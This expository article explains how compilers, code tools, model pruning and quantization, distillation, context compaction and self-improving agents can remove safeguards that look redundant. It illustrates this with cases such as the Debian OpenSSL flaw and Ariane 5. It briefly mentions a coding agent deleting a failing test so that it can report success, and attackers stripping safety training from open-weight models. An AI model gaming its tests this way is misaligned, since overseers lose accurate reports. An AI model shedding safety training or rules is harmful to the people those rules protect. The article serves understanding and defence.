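# How optimizers delete safety-relevant parts that look redundant

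## Optimizers and what they count as dispensable

Optimization, in computing, means changing a system so that it does better on a chosen measure, such as how fast a program runs, whether a model fits on a phone, or how many tasks a software agent finishes per dollar. People do some of this work by hand, and tools do much of it without anyone looking at each change. A good part of the gain comes from removing things like instructions a program never needs, numbers inside a model that barely affect its answers, and old messages in a long conversation. Most of what gets removed was useless, but sometimes it was a check or a rule whose only job was to prevent a harm, and it looked idle because the harm had not yet come up.

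An *optimizer*, in the broad sense used here, is any process, human-run or automatic, that changes a system and keeps the changes that score well on an objective. The *objective* is what the process measures and is meant to improve, such as running time, file size or the number of tasks solved. An *acceptance gate* is the test a change must pass before the optimizer keeps it. Gates can range from a formal proof to a programmer running the tests and seeing no errors.

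### A check that nobody has set off

Suppose an online shop's code includes a function (a small named piece of program) that rejects any order with a quantity below one. No customer has ever ordered a negative quantity. But if someone ordered minus three books and the function were missing, the shop would calculate a negative price and owe the customer money.

The shop's programmers have also written *unit tests*, short programs that each call one function with a chosen input and compare the result with the answer the programmer expects. Unit tests catch only what someone thought to try beforehand. The shop's tests order two books and check the total, but none of them tries a negative quantity. An *assertion* is a similar check inside the program itself. It states a condition that must hold at that point, such as that the total is not negative, and stops the program if the condition fails.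 Assertions can catch a bad order from a real customer, but only if they are left on in the released version, and programmers often switch them off.

A programmer or a tool then tries to shorten the code, keeping only changes that pass the unit tests. Deleting the quantity check makes the code shorter and every test still passes, so the deletion stays. Every order in the shop's records would have gone through just the same without the check.

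The quantity check was a *load-bearing component*, a part whose removal loses a property people rely on, whether or not the objective measures that property. It was also a *dormant component*, one that acts only under rare conditions, so ordinary tests never exercise it. Finally, it was a *safeguard*, a part whose purpose is to prevent a harm. Components often fit only some of these labels. For example, the function that adds up the price is load-bearing but not dormant, because it runs with every order, and anyone who deleted it would find out within seconds.

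Suppose the shop's payment service also refuses negative amounts. Deleting the quantity check then changes nothing, even for the customer who orders minus three books. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026), a study of AI agents that rewrite their own instructions, calls a deletion *masked* when it has no observable effect because another safeguard still blocks the same harm. The deletion does reduce the *margin*, the smallest number of further safeguards whose removal would let the harm through. In the shop, the margin falls from two to one.

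### Compilers and code tools

A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, must meet a much stricter standard than the shop's tests. cppreference's *As-if rule*, a page from a reference work on C and C++, gives the rule for C, which lets the compiler transform a program in any way that preserves its observable behaviour. Observable behaviour includes only the data the program has written to files by the time it ends, the prompts it shows a user, and its use of variables marked as volatile, which tells the compiler that something outside the program may read or change them. It doesn't include running time or what the program leaves in ordinary memory. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a program with *undefined behaviour*, meaning an error, such as reading past the end of an array, for which the language prescribes no result.

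Under this rule, the compiler would keep the shop's quantity check. It has to preserve the program's output for every input the code could receive, and an order for minus three books would produce different output without the check.

Repair tools rewrite a faulty program until it passes its tests, and refactoring tools are meant to tidy working code without changing what it does. Both often have little besides the tests to guide them, and other checks do not always help. In work by Chen and colleagues, cited by So and colleagues, repeated refinement of code removed validation logic, and a static scanner, which inspects code without running it, did not flag the loss.

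### Weights, and how training adds refusal

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no line of code that can be identified as the quantity check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A *weight* is a number that sets the strength of one connection, and a model may have billions of them. Training runs examples through the model, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Pre-training does this on an enormous body of text and gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves.

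Refusal of harmful requests usually comes from post-training. In the basic method, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe it, developers train the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals. They mix these pairs with ordinary requests and ordinary helpful answers, and the share of refusals can be small. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work, about 5 per cent is often enough to get safe responses to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts. One formula covers both kinds of example. For each sample answer, training lowers the quantity

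−Σ log p(next word | request, words so far),

which means that it raises the probability the model gives to each successive word of that answer. (Strictly, models work in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) A recipe for soup and a refusal to explain a bomb go through the same arithmetic and end up in the same set of weights. Nothing in the finished file marks which weights the refusals depend on, and this matters a good deal once someone starts removing weights to save space.

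*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares the basic method of training refusal with training on written reasoning that justifies the decision to refuse, and with preference optimization, which pushes the model towards the better of two candidate answers. Training does not always aim for a flat refusal. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a method that trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. The reason, according to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, is that many questions, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, can come from a hobbyist or from someone building explosives.

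Researchers commonly measure the result by the *refusal rate*, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the *attack success rate*, which is the share that it fulfils. The two need not add up to 100 per cent, because a badly damaged model may answer in gibberish instead of declining or fulfilling a request.

### Making a model smaller

Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes, more than most phones have available. Developers commonly reduce this size in three ways.

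*Pruning* removes weights, layers or other parts of a trained model. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the targets as weights or channels that contribute little to the output. The choice of what to remove therefore depends on how one measures that contribution. The simplest importance score is the size of the weight, because a weight close to zero hardly alters the signal that passes through it. Activation-aware methods also measure the strength of the signals when the model processes a sample of text, the *calibration data*. A weight that matters only for requests absent from that sample can get a low score. Pruning may remove scattered single weights or, in its structured form, whole neurons, channels or layers. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) recommends the structured form because it is easier to speed up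 on standard hardware.

*Quantization* keeps all the weights but rounds each one so it can be stored in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, four bits 16 and two bits four. If the available values lie 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15 and a weight of 0.02 becomes zero. At four bits, the eight-billion-weight model shrinks to about 4 gigabytes, plus a little overhead. Some methods consider how steeply the model's overall error rises as each weight changes, and round most carefully where rounding would increase the error most. They must compute that error on some text, so the choice of text matters here too.

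*Distillation* trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word, which carry more information. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by state-of-the-art models. Distillation removes nothing from the teacher, but if all the examples are mathematics problems, they contain no refusals for the student to copy.

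### Agents, harnesses and compaction

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* briefly defines an *agent* as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads the situation, picks a tool such as a web search or a computer command, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has finished the task. The *harness* is everything around the fixed model that makes this possible: the prompts, notes, rules and tool code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as agent = model + harness. In Anthropic's coding product, for example, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

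Some of an agent's safeguards are plain text. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) lists the modules that mainstream harnesses put in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model at the start. One module holds behavioural rules, including safety and policy constraints. Other safeguards are code. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists parts of a harness that include validation steps, permissions, and sandboxes, which limit what the agent can access.

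Long tasks overrun a model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. *Context compaction* replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary, which in many products the model itself writes. Anthropic says that Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and discard redundant tool outputs and messages. The default prompt reproduced in AWS's *Compaction*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, instructs the model to write down whatever would help it make progress on the task, such as its current state and next steps. It has no separate instruction to include prohibitions. A rule in the system prompt is normally not part of the text being summarized, but an instruction that the user typed two hours ago, such as "ask me before you delete anything", survives only if the summary includes it. Developers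 can write their own summarization prompt, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* suggests doing so when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs, but somebody has to notice the omission first.

Some agents go further and edit their own harness. Such a self-improving agent proposes a new version of its prompts and rules, runs the old and new versions on a batch of tasks, and uses a gate rule to decide whether to keep the new one. In a comparison of ten gate rules by So and colleagues, the simplest accepts the new version if it solves more tasks than the old one. Another splits the batch in two and requires a better result on one half and no worse a result on the other. When the gate counts only solved tasks, a safety rule counts in a version's favor only if it helps solve them. Many safety rules make tasks harder to solve, because checking who owns a password or asking for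 confirmation uses up steps.

### The deletion rules side by side

The rules below are simplified, and real tools often combine several of them.

| Optimizer | What it tries to improve | A part may go if | What the decision rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Speed or size of a program | its removal has no observable effect | The language's definition of "observable" |
| Repair or refactoring tool | Working or simpler code | no test fails without it | The test suite |
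| Pruning | Size and speed of a model | its importance score is low | The weights, often with calibration data |
| Quantization | Bits per weight | the rounding error is small | The weights, often with calibration data |
| Distillation | A small student's likeness to its teacher | the training prompts never call for it | The choice of prompts |
| Context compaction | Space in the context window | it is irrelevant to the current task | The summarization prompt and the model's judgement |
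| Self-improving agent | Tasks solved | the score does not fall without it | A batch of tasks |

The word "go" fits some of these rows only loosely. Quantization more often makes a part less precise than deletes it, and a distilled student model never had the part. The result may be the same for people who relied on the property.

The compiler must preserve only certain kinds of effect, though it must do so for all inputs, so it may remove safeguards whose benefit the language does not count as an effect, such as wiping a password from memory after use. Most of the other optimizers judge by a sample of tests, texts or tasks, so they may remove anything the sample does not trigger. A refactoring tool could easily delete the shop's quantity check for this reason, though a correct compiler would keep it.

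### Useless parts, attackers and flawed scores

Many parts are useless, and optimizers are meant to remove them. If a program multiplies 2 by 3 every time it runs, the compiler can write 6 instead with no loss. An optimizer goes wrong only when it removes a property that people rely on, and its own score may be a poor guide to whether it has. In *UniComp* (2026), for example, a pruned Llama model kept 84 per cent of its performance on knowledge questions but only 40 per cent on reasoning. Still, a part isn't necessarily needed just because it is small or rarely active. Treating every idle function as a hidden safeguard would end optimization and leave a lot of dead code, which has its own risks.

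Attackers remove safeguards on purpose. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, they can undo the safety training by training the model further or delete the code that filters its output. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall the weights after release. A pruning method, by contrast, does not measure the safeguard and may remove it as a side effect of saving space. Attacks prove that a safeguard can be removed while the rest of the model keeps working, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens by accident. A defence against one kind of removal may also do little against the other, because attackers look for ways around protections and compilers do not.

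An optimizer can also exploit a flawed score without removing anything. Bengio and colleagues use the term *goal misspecification* for an objective that imperfectly represents what the developer wants. For instance, training on human approval can produce a model that flatters its users, because people tend to rate flattery well. That model has learned a bad habit, so restoring a missing part wouldn't fix it. Exploiting a score and removing a safeguard both result from an objective that leaves out something people care about, and they sometimes happen together. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so it can report that all tests pass has done both.

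## What "nothing changed when it was removed" does and does not show

After the programmer in the shop example deleted the quantity check, every test still passed, and it was natural to conclude that the check had been doing nothing. Engineers and scientists run the same kind of trial on purpose. An *ablation* removes or disables one part of a system to find out what changes. When nothing changes, people tend to conclude that the part was useless, but that conclusion needs four premises that they rarely state:

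1. The tests included the conditions in which the part acts.
2. The measurement registers the part's effect.
3. No other part was covering for it.
4. The rest of the system will stay as it is.

Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

### Conditions that rarely come up

Suppose a part matters in one case out of 10,000, and a team removes it and tries the system on 1,000 cases picked at random from real use. Each case has a probability of 0.9999 of missing the problem, so the probability that at least one of them reveals it is

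1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. Nine times out of ten the part looks useless. An optimizer that tried 100 deletions of this kind, each on a fresh set of 1,000 cases, would keep about 90 of them. For a 95 per cent chance of noticing a single one, the team would need about 30,000 cases. Meanwhile, a shop with a million orders a day would run into the problem about 100 times daily.

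By the same formula, a team that sees no failures in 1,000 cases can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the part matters in fewer than about 3 cases per 1,000. That is good enough for a part that lays out receipts, but not for a check that prevents a large loss.

Real tests are often worse than this because programmers write them by hand instead of sampling real use. The choice of test cases can matter far more than their number. One test with a negative quantity would reveal the shop's missing check, even though running the existing tests a million times would not.

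Geneticists met this problem when a consortium of laboratories deleted the genes of baker's yeast one at a time. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* reports that cells survived the loss of any one of about 5,000 genes and that only about 1,000 were essential, so five-sixths of the genes looked dispensable on a rich laboratory medium. But Hillenmeyer and colleagues later grew the deletion strains under more than 1,100 conditions and concluded that 97 per cent of the genes were necessary for optimal growth in at least one of them, according to the review *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering*. That figure counts genes whose loss slowed growth, which is a much weaker effect than death. One such gene, PDR5, codes for a transporter that pumps drugs out of the cell. In *The impact of the genetic background on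 gene deletion phenotypes*, deleting it affected growth in the presence of the drug cycloheximide in all four strains tested. A laboratory that never added a drug could easily have concluded that PDR5 was redundant.

Maintenance engineers face the same problem with what they call *hidden functions*. The term belongs to reliability-centred maintenance, a method of choosing upkeep for each part of a machine based on how it can fail and what would follow. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines introduced the method to commercial aviation in 1978, according to Efficient Plant's *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (2003). A GE manual calls a function evident if the operating crew would normally notice its failure, and hidden if they might not. A backup generator has a hidden function because it can be broken for months before a power cut exposes the fault. *Failure Finding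 Task*, a guide from the maintenance software company UpKeep, says hidden failures usually affect protective parts and can make up 40 per cent of the ways a system fails, though it is unclear how widely that figure applies.

Hidden functions need tests of their own. In its standard, the US energy department (DOE, 1993) calls such a test a failure-finding task and reserves it for hidden failures that no other maintenance task would catch. For a generator, it means starting the engine on a schedule. If the generator fails once in ten years on average and staff start it once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for about six months, so the generator is out of order roughly 5 per cent of the time. With monthly starts, the figure falls to about 0.4 per cent. The method deals with parts that wear out, not parts that someone deletes, but nobody notices either loss in normal running, so in both cases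 someone has to create the rare condition deliberately to find it.

### A deletion that made the warnings stop

Debian is a free operating system that many servers run, and OpenSSL is a library that encrypts their connections. OpenSSL makes secret keys from random numbers. Its random number generator keeps a pool of unpredictable data, and programs add to the pool before they draw from it.

In April 2006 a user filed a Debian bug report, *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006), about warnings from Valgrind, a tool that detects when a program reads memory it has never filled. A Debian maintainer traced the warnings to two identical lines of code and asked on the OpenSSL developers' mailing list about removing them. According to the message reproduced in Klimov's *The perils of security tools* (2008), the maintainer had "no idea what effect this really has" on the random number generator and expected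 at most that its pool might receive less randomness.

The two lines did different jobs, as Hudson (2008) explained in *The actual change* after the flaw became public. One, in the function that hands out random numbers, mixed in whatever was in the caller's memory. This added little unpredictability at best, and the line was safe to remove. The other, in the function that adds data to the pool, mixed in most of the unpredictable data. Debian disabled both. Afterwards, according to *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009), the second function mixed in the length of the new data but not the data itself. The main thing that still varied was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives each running program. The Debian Wiki counts 32,767 possible streams of random numbers for each computer architecture. An attacker could generate all the possible keys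 in advance, in hours or days.

The change succeeded in stopping the warnings that prompted it. Servers still made keys and encrypted connections, and each key looked random on its own. The fault became visible only when someone compared keys. If all process IDs were equally likely, a little over 200 keys of the same kind, from different machines with the same architecture, would have given an even chance of finding two identical ones. A test that made one key on one machine could not have found the fault, however often someone ran it.

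The official advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), dates the first vulnerable version to September 2006. It appeared in May 2008, about 20 months later. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is one user's account of finding the flaw nearly a year before the announcement and not reporting it. Keys that servers had already made stayed weak after the code was fixed. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found weak keys on 751 of them. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30 per cent were still vulnerable almost six months later.

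Hudson, who had missed the difference between the two lines on a first reading of the change, thought it pointless to assign blame. A later Debian patch disables only the harmless line, and a comment beside that line now explains what it does and why tools may flag it.

### Parts that cover for each other

An ablation usually removes one part at a time. In the shop, deleting either the quantity check or the payment service's refusal of negative amounts causes no loss, because the other still stops the order for minus three books. Both results are correct, but if someone acts on both and deletes both protections, the order goes through.

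Testing after each deletion helps only if the tests include a negative order. Testing every pair of parts quickly becomes a lot of work. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 parts and about 12.5 million for the 5,000 yeast genes that cells can lose singly. If three safeguards protect against the same harm, even testing every pair is not enough. Engineers who know which safeguards overlap can switch off the others in a test copy before trying to remove one. If they don't know, they can at least estimate the margin, as researchers have begun to do for self-improving agents.

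### A circuit that used unconnected cells

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that no person designed. Thompson used a chip made of small cells, and software could set each cell's logic function and its connections to neighbouring cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a block of 100 cells and no clock. A program started with 50 random designs, tested each on the real chip, and bred new designs from the better ones with random changes. By generation 5,000, the best design appeared to work perfectly.

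Thompson then looked for cells that did nothing. He traced the wires and found that about half the cells had no path to the output. But tracing wires reveals only the connections that the chip's makers intended, so he also ran an ablation. A program picked cells at random, held each one's output constant, and kept the change if performance did not fall. Some cells with no wired path to the output mattered. Holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit, although no other cell took its output as an input. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced the circuit through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbours, but he did not establish which.

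This case shows the danger of deleting a part because it has no apparent function in a diagram. It is sometimes wrongly used as evidence that ablation fails, when ablation found the cells that the diagram had missed. Around two-thirds of the 100 cells were idle under the test conditions.

The ablation had a weakness, though. Fixing any one of certain cells in one corner reduced performance by too little for the program to detect, but fixing all of them caused a noticeable loss. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope himself for several minutes at a time to catch rare errors. Any optimizer that accepts one small change after another can accumulate losses in this way. If a test can't detect losses below half a per cent, twenty deletions that each reduce performance by 0.3 per cent will all pass, though together they reduce it by nearly 6 per cent. Comparing each version with the original, not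 just the previous version, would reveal the total.

Even a thorough ablation shows only how the system behaves in the conditions under which it was tested. When Thompson moved the best design to another region of the same chip, where the cells were nominally identical, its performance fell by about 7 per cent. The circuit worked over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when a light bulb heated the chip to 43 °C. Evolution had fitted the circuit to one region of the chip, so a cell that was idle there might not be idle elsewhere.

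### Chesterton's fence

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton gives the best-known rule about removing things nobody understands. He imagines a fence across a road and a reformer who wants to clear it away because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. If he can come back and explain what the fence is for, he may get permission to destroy it.

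Chesterton's fence sets a condition for removing something, though people often cite it as a reason to leave things alone. It also assumes that somebody put the fence there for a reason. That is a good assumption about a check that a programmer wrote, but a poor one about the cells of an evolved circuit or the weights of a language model. Nobody chose those one by one, and many may have no purpose. Asking doesn't always help either. The Debian maintainer asked on the mailing list, and the discussion didn't reveal the danger.

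Keeping every unexplained part also creates work and security risks. Someone has to read, test and adapt each old part whenever the code around it changes, and a team that isn't allowed to delete anything whose author has left will do more of this work every year. If the shop still accepts orders through a page built for an app it has since withdrawn, a flaw in that page gives attackers a way in, and staff may not be watching it. Security engineers call the sum of such entry points the *attack surface*, and deleting unused code is a standard way to reduce it.

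Old code can also cause a failure without any attacker, as it did when the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software from Ariane 4. Two identical units measured the rocket's orientation and movement, and an alignment function calibrated them while the rocket stood on the ground. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for a while after lift-off so that the crew could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets' software would match. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

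On Ariane 5, horizontal speed built up five times as fast as on Ariane 4. The alignment function tried to convert a number related to that speed into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

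Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to keep the unit's computer below 80 per cent of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or would stay far from values that would cause an error, which was true of the relevant variable on Ariane 4. The unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, as Furniss reported for FlightGlobal, but those flights were no evidence of how it would behave on a trajectory that Ariane 4 never flew. The board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

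Either the missing protection or switching off the alignment function at lift-off would have prevented this failure. The board recommended switching it off and, more generally, running no software function in flight unless the flight needs it. Switching it off would have been consistent with Chesterton's rule, since the function's purpose was known and no longer applied.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through a function it had stopped using in 2003, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled with the SEC, the US market regulator, without admitting or denying the findings. The function, called Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the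 code, which left Power Peg without a working stop, and did not retest it. The change had no effect for seven years because Power Peg was not in use.

In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. When trading began, orders with that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server, and it kept sending orders without a limit. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. While trying to stop this, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started there too.

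Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have prevented the loss, which supports the case for clearing out old code. But Knight kept it, and moving the counter disabled its safeguard. That change looked harmless only because Power Peg was out of use.

### When removal is justified

A workable rule must require a reason for keeping a part as well as for removing it. Before removing something that may be a safeguard, engineers should be able to explain what it was for and why it is no longer needed, as the Ariane engineers could have done for the alignment function. If nobody can explain it, as with most weights in a language model, they should remove it from a test copy and try to cause the harm it might prevent. They should create the rare condition in which that harm could occur, switch off any other safeguard known to block it, and measure the harm directly. They should repeat the test when the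 surroundings change, as with a new rocket or a reused setting.

A part that stays also needs attention. After the Knight case, an SEC official said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned, and what would limit the harm. Owners of unused code should be able to answer those questions too, or else delete the code or make sure that nothing can start it. Aviation has formal rules for such code. How much effort this deserves depends on the possible harm and on how easily someone could undo a mistake. A badly laid out receipt is easy to correct the next day, whereas Debian's weak keys stayed in use for months after the repair.

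For the shop, the trial would take a few minutes. A programmer would make a test copy without the quantity check, switch off the payment service's refusal, order minus three books and see whether the shop owed the customer money.

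## Compilers that remove security code

Deleting the shop's quantity check changes what the program does when someone orders minus three books, so a test can catch the deletion. Other safeguards never affect a program's output, even when they work. The best-known example is erasing a password from memory after use, and programmers have complained for more than twenty years that compilers delete the code that does it.

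### A password left in memory

The as-if rule protects only observable behaviour, such as what a program writes to files. CERT's *MSC06-C. Beware of compiler optimizations*, a page of secure-programming advice, quotes the relevant clause of the C standard. It lets a compiler leave out a calculation when it can work out that nothing uses the result and that the program loses no side effect it needs. The function below reads a password, checks it and then tries to erase it:

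```c
int log_in(void) {
    char password[64];
    read_line(password, 64);
    int ok = check(password);
    memset(password, 0, 64);   /* erase the password */
    return ok;
}
```

The library function `memset` fills a block of memory with one value, here zero. Writing a value to memory is called a *store*. A store is *dead* if no later statement reads the value, and *dead store elimination* deletes such stores to save time and space. Here the only statement after `memset` returns `ok`. By the rules of C, the `password` array then ceases to exist, so no valid statement can ever read the zeros. The compiler deletes the call, which leaves this:

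```c
int log_in(void) {
    char password[64];
    read_line(password, 64);
    return check(password);
}
```

Logging in works as before, but the password is still in memory. As Deng and Namjoshi explain in *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, returning from a function usually just moves a pointer that marks which memory is in use, so the 64 bytes keep the password until something else overwrites them. An attacker could find it in the file that an operating system saves after a crash, or through another bug that reads memory it shouldn't. According to D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, writing the zeros in a loop instead of calling `memset` doesn't help, because those stores are dead too.

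Ordinary tests cannot find the loss. MITRE's *CWE-733*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, points out that an analyst could find the password in memory, but that only the source code shows whether the programmer meant to erase it. The problem can also appear in code that was safe for years, because compilers keep getting better at finding dead stores. LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1, from August 2026, announce that Clang now removes stores to dead C++ objects more aggressively. (Clang and GCC are the two main open-source C compilers, and LLVM is the toolkit on which Clang is built.)

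Programmers disagree about how much protection erasing secrets from memory provides. In the discussion of *Constant-Time Coding Support*, a 2025 proposal to the LLVM developers from the security company Trail of Bits, a lead developer of RustCrypto, a set of cryptographic libraries, found it odd to worry about an attacker who can already read the memory of the computer doing the encryption. The maintainer of PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers, replied by citing Heartbleed, a bug that exposed servers' memory to strangers. Deleting the erasure does no harm as long as no such bug exists, but programmers rarely know whether one does.

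### Deleted null and overflow checks

Compilers also delete some checks for errors that are undefined behaviour in C. The language standard prescribes no result for these errors, so a compiler may optimize the program as if they never occur, which makes the checks look redundant.

The best-known case comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its TUN driver gives programs a virtual network device. In 2009 a developer wanted to stop hostile programs from tying up large amounts of memory through this driver, and the patch added the first of these lines:

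```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The `if` statement returns an error when `tun` is a null pointer, which holds the address zero and normally points to nothing. But the new line reads memory through `tun` before the check. Because reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, GCC treated `tun` as non-null after that read and deleted the check.

On most systems, reading address zero would have caused a crash. Red Hat explains that a default security setting let programs place their own data there, so an attacker could use the flaw to gain higher privileges. The developer had put the line in the wrong place, but the check would still have made the function return an error after reading a meaningless value. The compiler had removed the check, so the function continued with data the attacker had chosen.

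Compilers delete overflow checks in a similar way. A typical signed integer has a maximum of 2,147,483,647, and on most processors adding 10 to that gives −2,147,483,639. Programmers have used this to detect overflow by testing whether `x + 10 < x`. But as *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu et al., 2023) explains, signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may treat `x + 10` as always larger than `x` and delete the check. Testing `x > INT_MAX - 10` before adding is safe because the test itself never overflows.

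A compiler can also keep a check but move the operation it guards ahead of it. The database program PostgreSQL tested for a zero divisor and, if it found one, called an error function that never returned. The code did not mark the function as non-returning, so on some processors GCC moved the division ahead of the test, and the program divided by zero.

### Code whose timing leaks secrets

Cryptographic code must also hide how long it takes. Suppose it has to pick `a` or `b` depending on one bit of a secret key. An ordinary `if` makes the processor jump to one of two places, and the time this takes depends partly on whether the processor guessed the jump correctly. Someone who times the operation often enough can work out the bit, sometimes even over a network. Programmers therefore avoid the jump with arithmetic:

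mask = −bit

result = (mask AND a) OR (NOT mask AND b)

If the bit is 1, the mask is −1, which is all ones in binary, so the formula keeps `a` and zeroes out `b`. If the bit is 0, the mask is all zeros and the formula keeps `b`. The processor carries out the same steps either way. Programmers call such code *constant-time*, although its running time can vary as long as the variation doesn't depend on the secret.

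An optimizing compiler can undo this in two steps, which Trail of Bits traced in LLVM. First, one part of the compiler replaces the formula with a single "select" operation, which chooses between two values. On common PC processors, that operation first becomes a conditional move, which takes the same time for either bit. A later part of the compiler may then replace the conditional move with a jump, because jumps are often faster. In one example, a function always reads the first eight entries of a table so that an observer can't tell which one it uses. Clang 20.1, with only light optimization, turned it into code that jumps depending on the secret position and reads only that entry.

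*Breaking Bad* (2024) tested how often compilers introduce timing leaks into cryptographic code. Its 44,604 experiments covered 8 libraries, 11 algorithms, 6 processor architectures, many versions of 2 compilers, and 7 optimization levels. It found that compilers had introduced leaks into several libraries that developers had hardened against timing attacks. The researchers reported problems to five projects, including BoringSSL and Libsodium, though some of the problems were already in the source code.

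### Correct but insecure

D'Silva and colleagues coined the term *correctness-security gap* for cases where an optimization preserves what a program computes but breaks a security guarantee in its source code. This can happen even when the compiler has no bugs. Researchers had already proved that several of the optimizations involved, including dead store elimination, are correct.

This happens because a proof of correctness compares only what a given observer can see. Two programs count as equivalent for that observer if every run of one produces the same observations as some run of the other. In an example from D'Silva and colleagues, one program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, and another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. An observer who sees only the final y gets 6 from both and cannot tell them apart, but an observer who sees x can.

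Compiler proofs use an observer who watches an idealized C machine, where a function's variables vanish when it returns and running time doesn't exist. The two versions of `log_in` are equivalent to this observer, but the proof doesn't cover an attacker who can tell them apart by reading leftover memory. D'Silva and colleagues proposed repeating the proofs with a more detailed model of the machine.

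Another approach would be to let the compiler delete code freely and then check each deletion for leaks, but Deng and Namjoshi showed that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. By their definition, a program leaks if two runs with the same public input but different secrets produce different outputs, or if both runs finish and leave different values in memory. It is easier to check that a removed store was dead. A checker can compare the programs before and after the deletion and confirm that nothing reads the deleted value, in time polynomial in the program's size.

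No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether deleting a dead store leaks a secret. The proof takes any program R and adds two lines at the end. The first copies a secret into a variable, and the second overwrites that variable with zero. The overwrite is a dead store, so a compiler may delete it. Deleting it leaks the secret exactly when R finishes, because otherwise the program never reaches the copy. A perfect leak checker could therefore tell whether any program R finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Even for programs without loops, the problem is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method for it is known.

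These are worst-case results, and a function as short as `log_in` is easy to judge. Deng and Namjoshi also developed a practical algorithm that tracks which variables might hold secret data and deletes a dead store only when it can show that the deletion adds no leak. For example, it can delete a store if the program overwrites the same variable later on every path to the end. When in doubt, it keeps the store, so it runs in polynomial time but leaves some useless code behind.

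### How many such bugs people have found

Xu and colleagues carried out the broadest survey. They started with about 10,800 reports from the GCC and LLVM bug trackers and nearly a million changes to the Linux kernel, then used keywords and report categories to narrow these to 4,827 candidates. They spent about 1,500 hours reviewing the candidates by hand. They counted a bug only if it was absent when the code ran without optimization and the compiler had followed the language's rules.

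They found 122 such bugs of 48 types and reproduced 34 of those types. In 60 of the 122, the compiler deleted security-related code. Another 21 left sensitive data in memory too long or let it reach memory where it didn't belong, and 5 disrupted the program's timing. About half of the bugs could crash a program, and a fifth could leak information.

The survey shows that these bugs are real and varied, but it doesn't measure how common they are in typical programs. Its keyword filter misses bugs described in other words, and bug trackers don't include bugs that nobody noticed. The low count of timing bugs probably reflects where the researchers looked, since *Breaking Bad* found several leaks by testing cryptographic libraries directly.

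Even security specialists make mistakes when erasing sensitive data from memory. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) examined eleven open-source security projects. Four used erasing methods that could fail, and another four had a special erasing function but did not use it consistently.

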